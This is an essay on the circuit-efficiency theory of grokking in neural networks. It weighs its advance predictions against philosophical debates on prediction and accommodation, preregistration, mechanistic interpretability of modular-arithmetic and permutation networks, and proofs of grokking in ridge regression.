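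The bias may explain a delay in a grokking run that the team picked at random. The generalising circuit's logit had overtaken the memorising circuit's by about step 1,500. In the two-circuit model, test answers change as soon as this happens, but the test loss in this run did not start to fall until step 3,500. If the measure overestimates the generalising circuit's logit, that logit actually overtook the memorising circuit's later. The model's timing may also be wrong, and the measure isn't good enough to distinguish between these explanations.

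None of this affects the ungrokking curves, which plot test accuracy. It does affect the logit ratio and, to a lesser extent, P1, where the team used the same method to check that their generalising networks were free of memorisation. They also say that looking at these measures was very useful in forming their working theory. Ordinary grokking runs therefore helped to shape the theory, so its fit to them is accommodation. By their account, they looked for ungrokking and semi-grokking afterwards.

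### What the theory left unexplained

Varma and colleagues reported that, in their main example of semi-grokking, test accuracy spiked several times before it settled, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Shah, answering questions about the work, later said the spikes were probably due to a bug in the graphing code. He had no firm explanation for the fluctuating loss, but suggested that when two circuits are almost equally efficient, noise in training might make the network switch back and forth between them.

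A third anomaly was that test loss in the 1,532-pair run rose again at about 32 million epochs, long after the network had generalised. The team wrote that they did not know why. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the circuits' relative efficiency should not change while the dataset stays the same.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a possibly related drop in test accuracy. The drop was substantial and occurred when training continued far beyond the point of grokking, both in modular addition and in a second, simpler kind of network. Shah had written in 2023 that grokked networks in the DeepMind experiments kept their accuracy if the dataset stayed the same, even when training went on for much longer than grokking had taken. A rise in test loss is not the same as a fall in accuracy, so the two papers may describe different effects. But if the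 collapse turns out to be common, the circuit-efficiency theory will need another mechanism to explain it.

### The predictions that failed

The paper presents four predictions, all of them confirmed. But in the comments on the post announcing the paper, Shah wrote that the team had also tried some quantitative predictions inspired by the theory, and that these "fell pretty flat". He did not say how many there were, so nobody outside the team can work out what share of the theory's predictions succeeded.

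He described the simulation's power law relating norm to logits. If real circuits followed it, doubling the norm would always multiply the logits by $2^{\kappa}$, which is about 2.3 when κ is 1.2, whether the circuit is weak or strong. On a log-log plot of logits against norm, each circuit's points would lie on a straight line with slope κ.

Shah gave the measurements for P1 as an example of data that seemed to rule out the power law, unless the team had drawn the wrong conclusion from the random-answer networks. The same measurements confirmed the theory's ranking of the circuits.

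Varma suggested on AXRP that real networks may not strengthen a circuit by scaling all its weights together, which is the assumption behind the power law. A network with spare capacity could instead make a second copy of the circuit. Two separate copies double both the logits and the sum of the squared weights, so the norm rises by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. Doubling the logits by scaling a single circuit with κ = 1.2 would raise the norm by a factor of about 1.78. Varma also thought a memorising circuit might gradually turn into a different one as it grew or shrank. In either case, the relation between norm and logits would change during training, and no single κ would describe it.

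The failure matters most for P4, because without a measured κ the theory could fit either a lasting mixture of circuits or one dominant circuit.

Varma suggested a further numerical test for later work. If κ is low enough, a little memorising should persist even with a large training set, which would leave a small gap between training and test performance. He told Filan that this gap does exist and that its size should be predictable at any dataset size from the measured efficiencies of the two circuits. Shah was more cautious. When a commenter asked about networks with more parameters, he said he expected no major qualitative changes in most respects, but had learned from experience not to attempt quantitative predictions yet.

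| Prediction | How strictly the theory implies it | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: memorising gets less efficient as the dataset grows, generalising does not | Directly; it is the theory's premise | Confirmed in networks with only one circuit | Random answers may be a poor substitute for real memorising, and circuits may behave differently when they share weights |
| P2: accuracy collapses abruptly below a critical subset size | Strictly, if there are no intermediate circuits; the theory gives no number for the size | Confirmed in modular addition, with similar collapses in many other tasks | Nobody defined "abruptly" beforehand, and the critical size depends on where training starts |
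| P3: weight decay does not affect final accuracy after ungrokking | Strictly, if the ranking of the circuits is the same at all logit sizes | Confirmed in modular addition and most of nine other tasks | The exceptions may be unfinished runs or real failures |
| P4: semi-grokking near the critical size | Not strictly; the theory also allows one circuit to take over | At least 6 of 200 runs | Longer training might have turned many of them into full grokking |
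| Power law between norm and logits | Assumed in the simulation; P1 and P2 do not need it | Apparently false | The team may have measured the wrong quantities |

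## The case for giving confirmed advance predictions special weight

Varma and colleagues attach particular importance to having predicted ungrokking and semi-grokking before looking for them. In their conclusion, they write that theirs is the only explanation they know of that has made and confirmed "such surprising advance predictions", and that this gives them significant confidence in it. They are a little more cautious when they discuss networks that grok without weight decay, where they say they are confident that circuit efficiency is at least one part of the true explanation when weight decay is present.

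Whether theirs is the only such explanation depends on how surprising a prediction has to be. *Omnigrok*, which traces grokking to large starting weights, also led to new observations. According to IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, the *Omnigrok* team enlarged the starting weights of networks that classify images, judge the sentiment of film reviews or predict the properties of molecules, and produced grokking where nobody had seen it before. Grokking on a new task is arguably less surprising than grokking in reverse, but only by degree. It's also not obvious why predicting a result before the experiment should strengthen the evidence.

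### Why success in advance is impressive

In the nineteenth century, critics of theories about unobservable things complained that scientists could always adjust such theories to fit the known facts. William Whewell, an English philosopher of science, pointed out that some of these theories also predicted facts that nobody had yet observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, so it must be true.

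A modest case for giving confirmed advance predictions special weight is that they make luck an unlikely explanation for a theory's success. They do not show that the theory is true, because false theories have also made impressive novel predictions. Philosophers cite Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and the prediction of Neptune, which Adams and Le Verrier based partly on assumptions that turned out to be false.

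Patrick Maher defended a claim of this kind in 1988 with a thought experiment. One person watches a coin land 99 times, in no obvious pattern, then lists the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people make the same predictions and the same 99 tosses support them, yet most of us would be much more willing to bet on heads if the second person predicted it.

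Maher's explanation is that the predictor's success is evidence of an ability to foresee the tosses. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in $2^{99}$, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion. Even if we had thought that only one person in a billion could reliably foresee coin tosses, that ability would now be a far better explanation than luck. The person who recited the sequence would have matched it with or without such an ability.

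The DeepMind predictions provide much less protection against luck. If a team with no insight into grokking had an even chance of getting each of three independent yes-or-no predictions right, it would get all three right one time in eight. But P1 to P4 aren't independent, since P2 to P4 all rely on the efficiencies described in P1.

Marc Lange showed in 2001 that successful advance predictions can carry no extra weight. In his version of the coin example, the tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and we are about equally confident that the pattern will continue whether the person predicted the first 99 tosses or only watched them. In the original example the sequence was irregular, so the predictor's success was our only sign that something connected the tosses, whereas in Lange's version we can see the connection for ourselves.

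The circuit-efficiency theory is closer to the alternating sequence in this respect. If memorising needs more norm as the dataset grows, that explains why test accuracy rises on a large dataset and implies that it should fall on a small one. A reader can follow this argument without knowing when anyone first made it. The team also guessed that each plateau in semi-grokking ends when the network finds a more efficient generalising circuit. This guess is less closely connected to the rest of the theory, because it could be right even if memorising were never the more efficient option.

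### Why the date might not matter

John Stuart Mill rejected Whewell's view. In 1843 he wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers put much weight on them.

The logical objection to giving advance predictions special weight is hard to answer, because whether a theory implies a result depends only on the content of the theory and the result. Suppose an old notebook showed that the DeepMind team had seen ungrokking a month before they thought of circuit efficiency. The derivation would be just as valid, the measured norms would be the same, and networks would still lose their test accuracy when trained further on small subsets of the data. It is hard to name any fact about neural networks that we would have to give up.

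General relativity gained support from explaining the shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. If the most important thing were whether a theory predicted a result before anyone observed it, the bending of starlight, which expeditions measured during the 1919 eclipse, should have counted for much more than Mercury's orbit. The historian Stephen Brush argued that scientists did not give new results this extra weight when they assessed relativity, and he reached similar conclusions about the big bang and theories of plasma in space. He made an exception for Mendeleev's periodic table, but Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute even that case.

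In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason is what strengthens the hypothesis. In his view, a mere guess gains no value from being made before the data are seen.

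Colin Howson later made a similar argument using probabilities. Suppose two rival theories start out equally probable. One implies a certain result as it stands. The other contains an adjustable number, which its supporters set so that it implies the result too. The adjusted version makes every claim of the unadjusted one plus a claim about the number, so it cannot be more probable and will usually be less. This extra claim puts it at a disadvantage to its rival, and would do so equally if the result had come later.

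Using data to build a hypothesis doesn't always weaken their support for it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of averaging a class's test scores and claiming that the result is the class average. Nothing could support that claim better than the scores themselves. Ronald Giere had argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Mayo replies that some average will fit the scores whatever they are, but a false claim about the average will not.

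### Timing as a sign of how a theory was built

Many philosophers who value prediction accept that the timing of a prediction does not matter in itself. They defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak predictivism, the thesis that a successful prediction is a sign that the theory has some other merit. This thesis is compatible with Mill's logical point. It also explains why the merit of general relativity doesn't depend on when astronomers noticed the shift in Mercury's orbit, since Einstein did not adjust his theory to produce it.

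The timing of a prediction can reveal fudging. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This matched the result but fit poorly with everything else people believed about matter. Peter Lipton argued that scientists who need to explain a known result may force a theory to fit it without noticing that they have made the theory worse. They can't do this with a result they don't yet know.

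Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober described a related danger, overfitting, in 2004. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of a dataset and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from the whole dataset. Measurements contain random errors, and Annie may have fitted some of those errors along with the real pattern. Judging a neural network by its training accuracy has much the same problem.

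Hitchcock and Sober don't conclude that Penny's theory is always better. If we can see both theories, we may be able to estimate their future accuracy directly with a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Each additional parameter has to raise the first term by more than 1 to be worth including. If Penny's and Annie's theories have the same score, it makes no difference who predicted what. The history is useful when we don't know the theories or can't tell how their authors arrived at them.

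John Worrall's account applies more directly to grokking. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, whose values the core leaves open. For example, the core idea that light is a wave does not determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the version of the wave theory that has this wavelength, but only if there is already independent evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the correct pattern for a single slit, that pattern supports the core idea itself.

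Semi-grokking resembles the first experiment with sodium light. The core of the circuit-efficiency theory doesn't specify κ, which determines whether evenly matched circuits should coexist. Varma and colleagues found semi-grokking, which implies, if the theory is right, that such circuits do coexist in their networks. Had they found only full grokking or none, they could have concluded that the circuits don't coexist, and kept the core. On Worrall's view, P4 gives the core little support, even though the team predicted the effect in advance.

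For Worrall, what matters is whether the theorist needed a result to construct the theory, not whether the theorist already knew it. P2 follows from the core without any value for κ, and so does P3 as long as the ranking of the circuits stays the same. The estimates of $D_{\text{crit}}$ from measured norms and from ungrokking also roughly agree. The team did not need the ungrokking curves to estimate $D_{\text{crit}}$ from the norms, so this agreement would count as a modest success even if they had already seen both sets of data.

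Roger White argued that a theory's advance success should matter even to someone who has all the scientific evidence, because we never know exactly how reliable our methods are. He compared a theorist to an archer whose hits show how well she aims. If she built her theory to fit the data, the fit is no evidence that she chooses theories well, but an advance success suggests that her way of choosing them tends to lead to the truth. Critics reply that the support for a theory should not depend on what went on in its author's mind. In the case of grokking, White's argument gives us some reason to take the DeepMind team's next theory seriously, but three or four related successes are a short record from which to judge anyone's reliability.

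### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on each judgement. Let $T$ be the claim that the circuit-efficiency theory is broadly right, and $U$ the claim that ungrokking occurs. The probabilities here are invented solely to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a reader gives $T$ a probability of 0.3 before the experiment. The reader thinks that ungrokking has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Once the experiment shows ungrokking, the probability of the theory becomes

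$$P(T \mid U) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.27}{0.48} \approx 0.56.$$

The result has nearly doubled the reader's confidence. But catastrophic forgetting was already familiar. A reader who gives more weight to this might put the probability of ungrokking at 0.7 even if the theory is wrong. The calculation is then

$$P(T \mid U) = \frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.76} \approx 0.36,$$

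which is hardly an increase on 0.3. The paper's reviewers seem to have had a similar concern. Varma told Filan that they asked many questions about how ungrokking differed from catastrophic forgetting, and that a newer version of the paper has a whole section on the difference.

The more specific predictions can make up for this. Suppose the reader thinks that, given that ungrokking happens, there is a 0.8 probability that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect it if the theory is right, and a 0.2 probability if the theory is wrong. Confirming this as well would raise the theory's probability from 0.36 to about 0.69. Ordinary forgetting gives no particular reason to expect that result, so P3 may support the theory more than the more striking discovery of ungrokking does. For the same reason, the few tasks in which weight decay did seem to matter are a more serious problem for the theory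 than they might appear.

These formulas do not include dates. Taken literally, they seem to imply that a known result can never support a theory. Once we are certain of a result, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is right, so learning that the theory implies it changes nothing. Mercury's orbit would then have given no support to general relativity. Howson's solution was to use the probabilities we would have assigned without knowing the result. On this approach, we would ask how likely ungrokking would have seemed without the experiment, whether the theory or the experiment came first.

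Timing can still affect the reader's estimates. Suppose the reader sees a one-in-five chance that the team worked out the derivation with hindsight and that the probability of ungrokking under the theory is really only 0.3. That probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.78 overall, and the reader ends up at 0.53 instead of 0.56. With these numbers, doubts about the order of events matter far less than whether ungrokking was surprising. The suspicion would have to be much stronger to matter as much, and the derivation is short enough for readers to check.

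### What outsiders can verify about the order

Varma and colleagues published the theory, the predictions and the results together in September 2023, so we mostly have to rely on the team's own account of which came first.

On the AXRP podcast, Varma described his team's approach as repeatedly proposing a theory and testing its predictions. He compared this to careful work in the natural sciences and thought companies had too little incentive to do it. It's a sensible way to find a good theory, but it makes the order of events harder to reconstruct. A team working this way may revise its theory after each test, so the published version can reflect some of the results. Varma did not say how many rounds the team went through or which version of the theory came before which experiment.

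He gave Filan a more specific account of semi-grokking. He said the team first reasoned that the efficiencies of the two circuits must cross at some dataset size, and then asked what would happen there. They "did some maths" in their theoretical model and found that either one circuit would take over or the two would coexist.

The paper gives some indirect support to this account, because it presents both outcomes and states that the theory does not determine which one occurs. If the team had seen semi-grokking first and worked backwards, they could easily have assumed a κ below 2 and claimed that the theory required this result. Leaving the question open makes P4 a weaker prediction, but also makes it less likely that they tailored the theory to the result.

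Varma and colleagues chose the dataset sizes for the semi-grokking runs using their estimate of $D_{\text{crit}}$ from measured norms, so at least some of the measurements for P1 must have come before those runs. We can't tell from this whether the theory came before the measurements.

People can misremember what a theory predicted. On the podcast, Varma first said that the team could predict the exact dataset size at which ungrokking occurs. When Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that the theory gives no such number. The slip was small, and the paper doesn't make the same claim, but a written record from before the experiment would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

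Making a prediction in advance can also have a disadvantage. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) defends an argument opposed to Whewell's. Scientists who fit a theory to existing data have less reason to manipulate or fabricate the data to suit it, whereas scientists who have already committed to a prediction may want a particular result, which can influence how they collect and interpret the data.

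This matters even when researchers are honest. The number of semi-grokking runs, for example, depended on when the team stopped training. Nothing suggests that they chose the stopping point to get a better result, and they reported the problem themselves. This is less of a concern for ungrokking because its runs reach their final state sooner and other researchers can easily repeat the experiment.

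A later prediction has a clearer public record. Varma and colleagues had suggested that a second pressure also favours generalising circuits, which would explain why some networks grok without weight decay. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who studied how scientists defend their theories against awkward results, would have asked whether this addition predicts anything new. On AXRP in 2024, Filan proposed a test: find a network that groks without weight decay, then train it further on subsets of the training data of different sizes. The network should ungrok when the subset is smaller than some critical size.

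Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but he did not say whether the team had already tried it. The podcast is dated, so outsiders could verify that the prediction came before any later experiment. But he warned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary for every kind of efficiency, and defenders could use this to save the theory if the experiment failed.

### Preregistration

Preregistration is a more systematic way to establish that a prediction came before the result. Researchers deposit a dated document with their predictions and planned analysis before they run an experiment. Anyone can then compare that document, including any predictions that failed, with the reported results.

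Mayo's work explains why the failures matter. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. She contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. A hypothesis that researchers pick afterwards because it did well has not passed a severe test.

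Ungrokking isn't a chance correlation of this kind, since it appeared in many runs and on several tasks. But if the team had preregistered its quantitative predictions, readers would know how many failed. The team could also have specified in advance how steeply test accuracy had to fall for P2 to succeed, what accuracy counted as semi-grokking and how long each run would last.

*State of the field* distinguishes two kinds of inference, from data to a phenomenon and from a phenomenon to a theory. Defining a steep fall is part of the first. If researchers decide that the fall was abrupt only after seeing the curves, hindsight has affected their description of the phenomenon before anyone asks whether the theory explains it.

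In a recent example of preregistration in machine learning, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether different networks represent the same inputs in similar ways. One common measure finds the inputs that each network places closest to a given input, its nearest neighbours, and counts how many of them two networks share. Earlier researchers had found that this overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs.

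Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse comes at least partly from always counting the same number of neighbours. The ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 inputs are usually much closer than the ten nearest among 1,000, so the comparison becomes more demanding as inputs are added. If this is right, the overlap should be more stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In a preregistered test on networks that represent sentences, the overlap did stay nearly stable. They found the same for the last layer of vision networks but labelled that result exploratory, which lets readers distinguish it from a confirmed advance prediction.

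They also proved theorems about two simple theoretical models. One theorem implies that two networks trained with different objectives can represent the same inputs as closer together even though the actual distances differ. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions of both theorems within the models, but several of the predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. Preregistration makes the successes more credible, but it doesn't extend the theorems to networks that violate their assumptions.

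Preregistration is also easier to get around in machine learning than in medical trials. A trial may take years and involve hundreds of patients, whereas a researcher can train a small network privately, see what happens and then register the result as a prediction. The registration date would not show that the experiment came first. This matters especially for modular addition, where experiments need little computing power.

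Researchers could still explore as Varma described, revising a theory as often as they like on one task, and then register its predictions for others. The nine additional tasks in the grokking work would have been well suited to this, with a stated rule for deciding whether weight decay affected the outcome. An even better test would use a network that another laboratory has not finished training, because the theorists could not have checked the answer beforehand.

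## The case for trusting inspection and proof over surprise

Preregistration can show that a prediction came before its result, but a false theory can still make a correct prediction. Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can read every weight. If they can find the mechanism inside the network, or prove that it must produce the effect, it may not matter whether anyone made a novel prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) claims, with grokking as its example, that inspecting a network's internals can show how it learned an algorithm as well as how it runs one.

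### How the network adds

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart adds by turning numbers into angles, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding two turns of the hand. The network uses several clocks at once, each with 113 positions and its own speed $k$. On a given clock, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The calculation has three steps:

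1. Look up the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. Multiply the two cosines together and subtract the product of the two sines, which gives the cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. A similar rule gives its sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is right, and add up the results from all the clocks to get the logit.

The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would hardly be enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, close to the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

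A network could contain these waves without relying on them, so Nanda and colleagues removed them from the logits one frequency at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

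They then made the same deletions at earlier points in training. The loss with only the key frequencies left measures how well the trigonometric method works by itself, and the loss on training pairs without those frequencies measures how well the network does from memory. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its training answers came to depend more and more on the trigonometric method, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised.

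The test-accuracy curve could not have provided this evidence. It counts against the idea that a network wanders among equally good solutions until it finds the general one by chance, since the general one had been growing for thousands of epochs. But these measurements could not have been used to forecast the change, because making them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen.

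### Clocks and pizzas

Finding an algorithm in one network doesn't show that similar networks use it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second method. It also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. They call this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the disc into slices.

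The method has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The pizza algorithm's logits therefore shrink as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

$$\bigl|\cos\bigl(w_k(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The clock algorithm's logits consist of the second factor alone.

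An ordinary one-layer transformer used the clock algorithm. A transformer with constant attention, which could not vary the weight it gave each input, used the pizza algorithm. Both answered every pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between these extremes. The more common algorithm switched abruptly from pizza to clock as attention increased, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. The numbers formed circles in only about a third of the one-layer networks. The others used arrangements such as lines and looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

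Their comparison of the two formulas shows how easily an inspection could go wrong. Once they had isolated a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, even though the network wasn't using it. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have attributed the rest to noise. Varma and colleagues also looked for clock-style logits when they separated the memorising circuit from the generalising one, so in a pizza network their method would count part of the generalising circuit's output as memorisation.

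The clock algorithm's trigonometric identities also occur outside small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same identities in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

### Two explanations of the same network

The clock and pizza networks differed in design, but two teams studying permutations used the same network design for the same task and still came to different conclusions. The task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs.

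Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each permutation $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square table of numbers. It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. This sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case. The proposal also did well when the team removed parts of the network. Deleting the component that matched the main matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

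In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They concluded that its neurons check where individual objects go. Suppose a neuron tests whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to one of five middle positions, which the neuron gives the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The second permutation moves one of these middle positions to position 5, and the neuron takes the negative of that position's value. The two numbers cancel exactly when the two middle positions match, which means that object 1 ends up in position 5. Enough checks of this kind identify the combined permutation.

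Stander and colleagues tested this by interfering with 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, which is consistent with only cancellation mattering. A neuron in these networks outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so its output is the same for a negative total as for a true cancellation. Using the absolute value instead should therefore help, and it did lower the loss. They argued that the matrix account gave no reason to expect this, and that most of the evidence for it fitted their own account equally well.

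In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. When each matrix is applied to a certain small set of vectors, it only shuffles them. In the most common case, the neurons are built from five such vectors, one for each object. This explains why the weights look like entries of matrices and why a neuron responds to where an object goes.

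They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked the way Stander and colleagues described, and the results went in the same direction. By Mayo's standard these tests were not severe, since a false account could pass them too.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would be unlikely to pass. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer's logit leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the differences between the two networks can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

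Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the program also has to be faster than that. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks. For most of the rest it guaranteed nothing, and when Wu and colleagues examined these networks, many did not fit the explanation. When the program used the explanation based only on where objects go, it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because a partly correct explanation can also lead to a useless guarantee.

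They claim to understand only about half of these networks, even though the networks have one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task completely. Some of the networks that did not fit their explanation had a larger norm and a higher loss than the others, which suggests that training had left them with a poor solution. Varma and colleagues similarly found that some networks trained on modular addition ended up with inefficient generalising circuits.

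Another result is harder to reconcile with the circuit-efficiency theory. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks usually learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices rather than another, although by their account the second set would have given better performance for the same norm. A possible explanation from Wu and colleagues is that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons with the first set and 100 with the second. The result is compatible with the efficiency theory if training rarely finds the larger circuit, but then efficiency alone doesn't determine which circuit a network learns.

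### A proof that grokking must occur

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved results about training, whereas the guarantees for permutation networks concern what a finished network does. Their proofs cover ridge regression, which fits a linear model to data with a weight-decay penalty. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Training starts from random weights. They assume that some setting of the weights gives exactly the right output for every input, that the data contain no errors, and that there are many more weights than training examples.

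A model with two weights shows where the delay comes from. Suppose both weights should be 0 but start at 1, and the only training example involves just the first weight. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, the first weight shrinks by about 10% per step and reaches 0.1 after 22 steps. The data don't affect the second weight, so it shrinks only through weight decay, by 0.1% per step, and takes about 2,300 steps to reach 0.1. For most of that time, the model fits its training example well but gives bad answers for any input that involves the second weight.

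The general proof follows the same idea. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is above some small level, and $t_2$ the first at which the test error has fallen to a chosen level. With step size η and weight decay λ, the bounds have the form

$$t_1 \le \frac{A}{\eta}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{B}{\eta\lambda},$$

where neither $A$ nor $B$ depends on λ. Halving a small λ therefore doubles the minimum wait for good test performance without changing the limit on $t_1$. Xu and colleagues also prove that, with enough training examples, the test error does eventually become small. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir had not shown that the early solution generalises badly and the later one well, and for this linear model the new proof establishes both.

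In experiments with 100 training examples and 1,000 weights, the measured times varied with weight decay and the size of the starting weights much as the bounds imply. Xu and colleagues then trained both layers of a small non-linear network. They claim in the abstract that the bounds also capture grokking in such networks, but the experiment shows only that the times change in the expected directions. The target was also zero for every input, so the network had no rule to learn.

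### What a linear model can establish about a transformer

The theorem refutes any theory in which grokking requires several layers or competing circuits. Varma and colleagues avoid this problem because they claim only that their three ingredients are sufficient.

The linear model's result is much weaker evidence about what happens in a transformer. The linear model generalises badly because the data never correct some of its random starting values. In modular addition, much of the poor generalisation seems to come from something the network has learned, since Nanda and colleagues found that it first fits the training pairs without the key frequencies. Weight decay removes both obstacles. Without it, the linear model would never generalise, whereas Power and colleagues saw a transformer grok.

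Theorems by Lyu and colleagues on early and late training apply to non-linear networks, but Xu and colleagues point out that these theorems do not prove that grokking occurs. To apply the ridge-regression theorem to a transformer, one would have to inspect the transformer and show that leftover starting values keep its test accuracy low, which the theorem itself can't establish.

### Compared with a successful prediction

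Good inspection also involves prediction. When Stander and colleagues replaced the network's activation function with the absolute value, they tested a consequence of their theory that they had not used to build it. Such an intervention tests a claim about how a finished network computes its answers, whereas ungrokking tests a claim about what further training will do to the network.

Nanda and colleagues came close to the second kind of claim. They wrote that the trigonometric circuit has lower weight than the memorising one, so weight decay should favour it. That is nearly the premise of the efficiency theory. But they studied networks that grokked, and inspecting such a network doesn't show that the memorising circuit would have the lower weight if there were only a few hundred training examples. Knowing the algorithm isn't enough either, because, as Varma and colleagues note, many different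 circuits can carry out the same algorithm, and they may need different norms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still said that researchers could explain these algorithms better than the training that produces them, and described closing that gap as an open problem.

Removing the key frequencies is better evidence that a particular network adds with sines and cosines than any forecast about its test accuracy. Ungrokking is more direct evidence that training favours whichever circuit needs less norm, because the experimenters changed the size of the dataset and the favoured circuit changed with it. A proof for transformers would be stronger still, but it looks a long way off. Xu and colleagues tried to extend their result to a two-layer network in which only the hidden layer is trained and the target is always zero, and found it hard to prove even that such a network overfits.

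## The case for demanding quantitative predictions

A theory can make numerical predictions that researchers can check even if it falls well short of a proof about transformers. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) argue that a mature theory should make such predictions. They want a "learning mechanics" modelled on the branches of physics, which would start from the rules of training and make exact quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments could confirm or refute. They expect it to describe averages over many weights or examples, and to be accurate for typical networks rather than give guarantees for the worst case.

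By this standard, ungrokking is only a modest success, since the circuit-efficiency theory predicted the collapse in test accuracy but no numbers for it.

Numerical predictions are useful evidence because they are hard to get right by luck. Suppose we know only that a grokking delay lies between 1,000 and 41,000 steps, and we consider each doubling within that range equally likely. A guess would then come within about 20% of the true delay roughly one time in nine, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But how much a correct prediction supports a theory also depends on where the number came from. A theory may imply the number outright or only after researchers have measured some constants, and a forecast made by fitting a curve may not depend on any theory.

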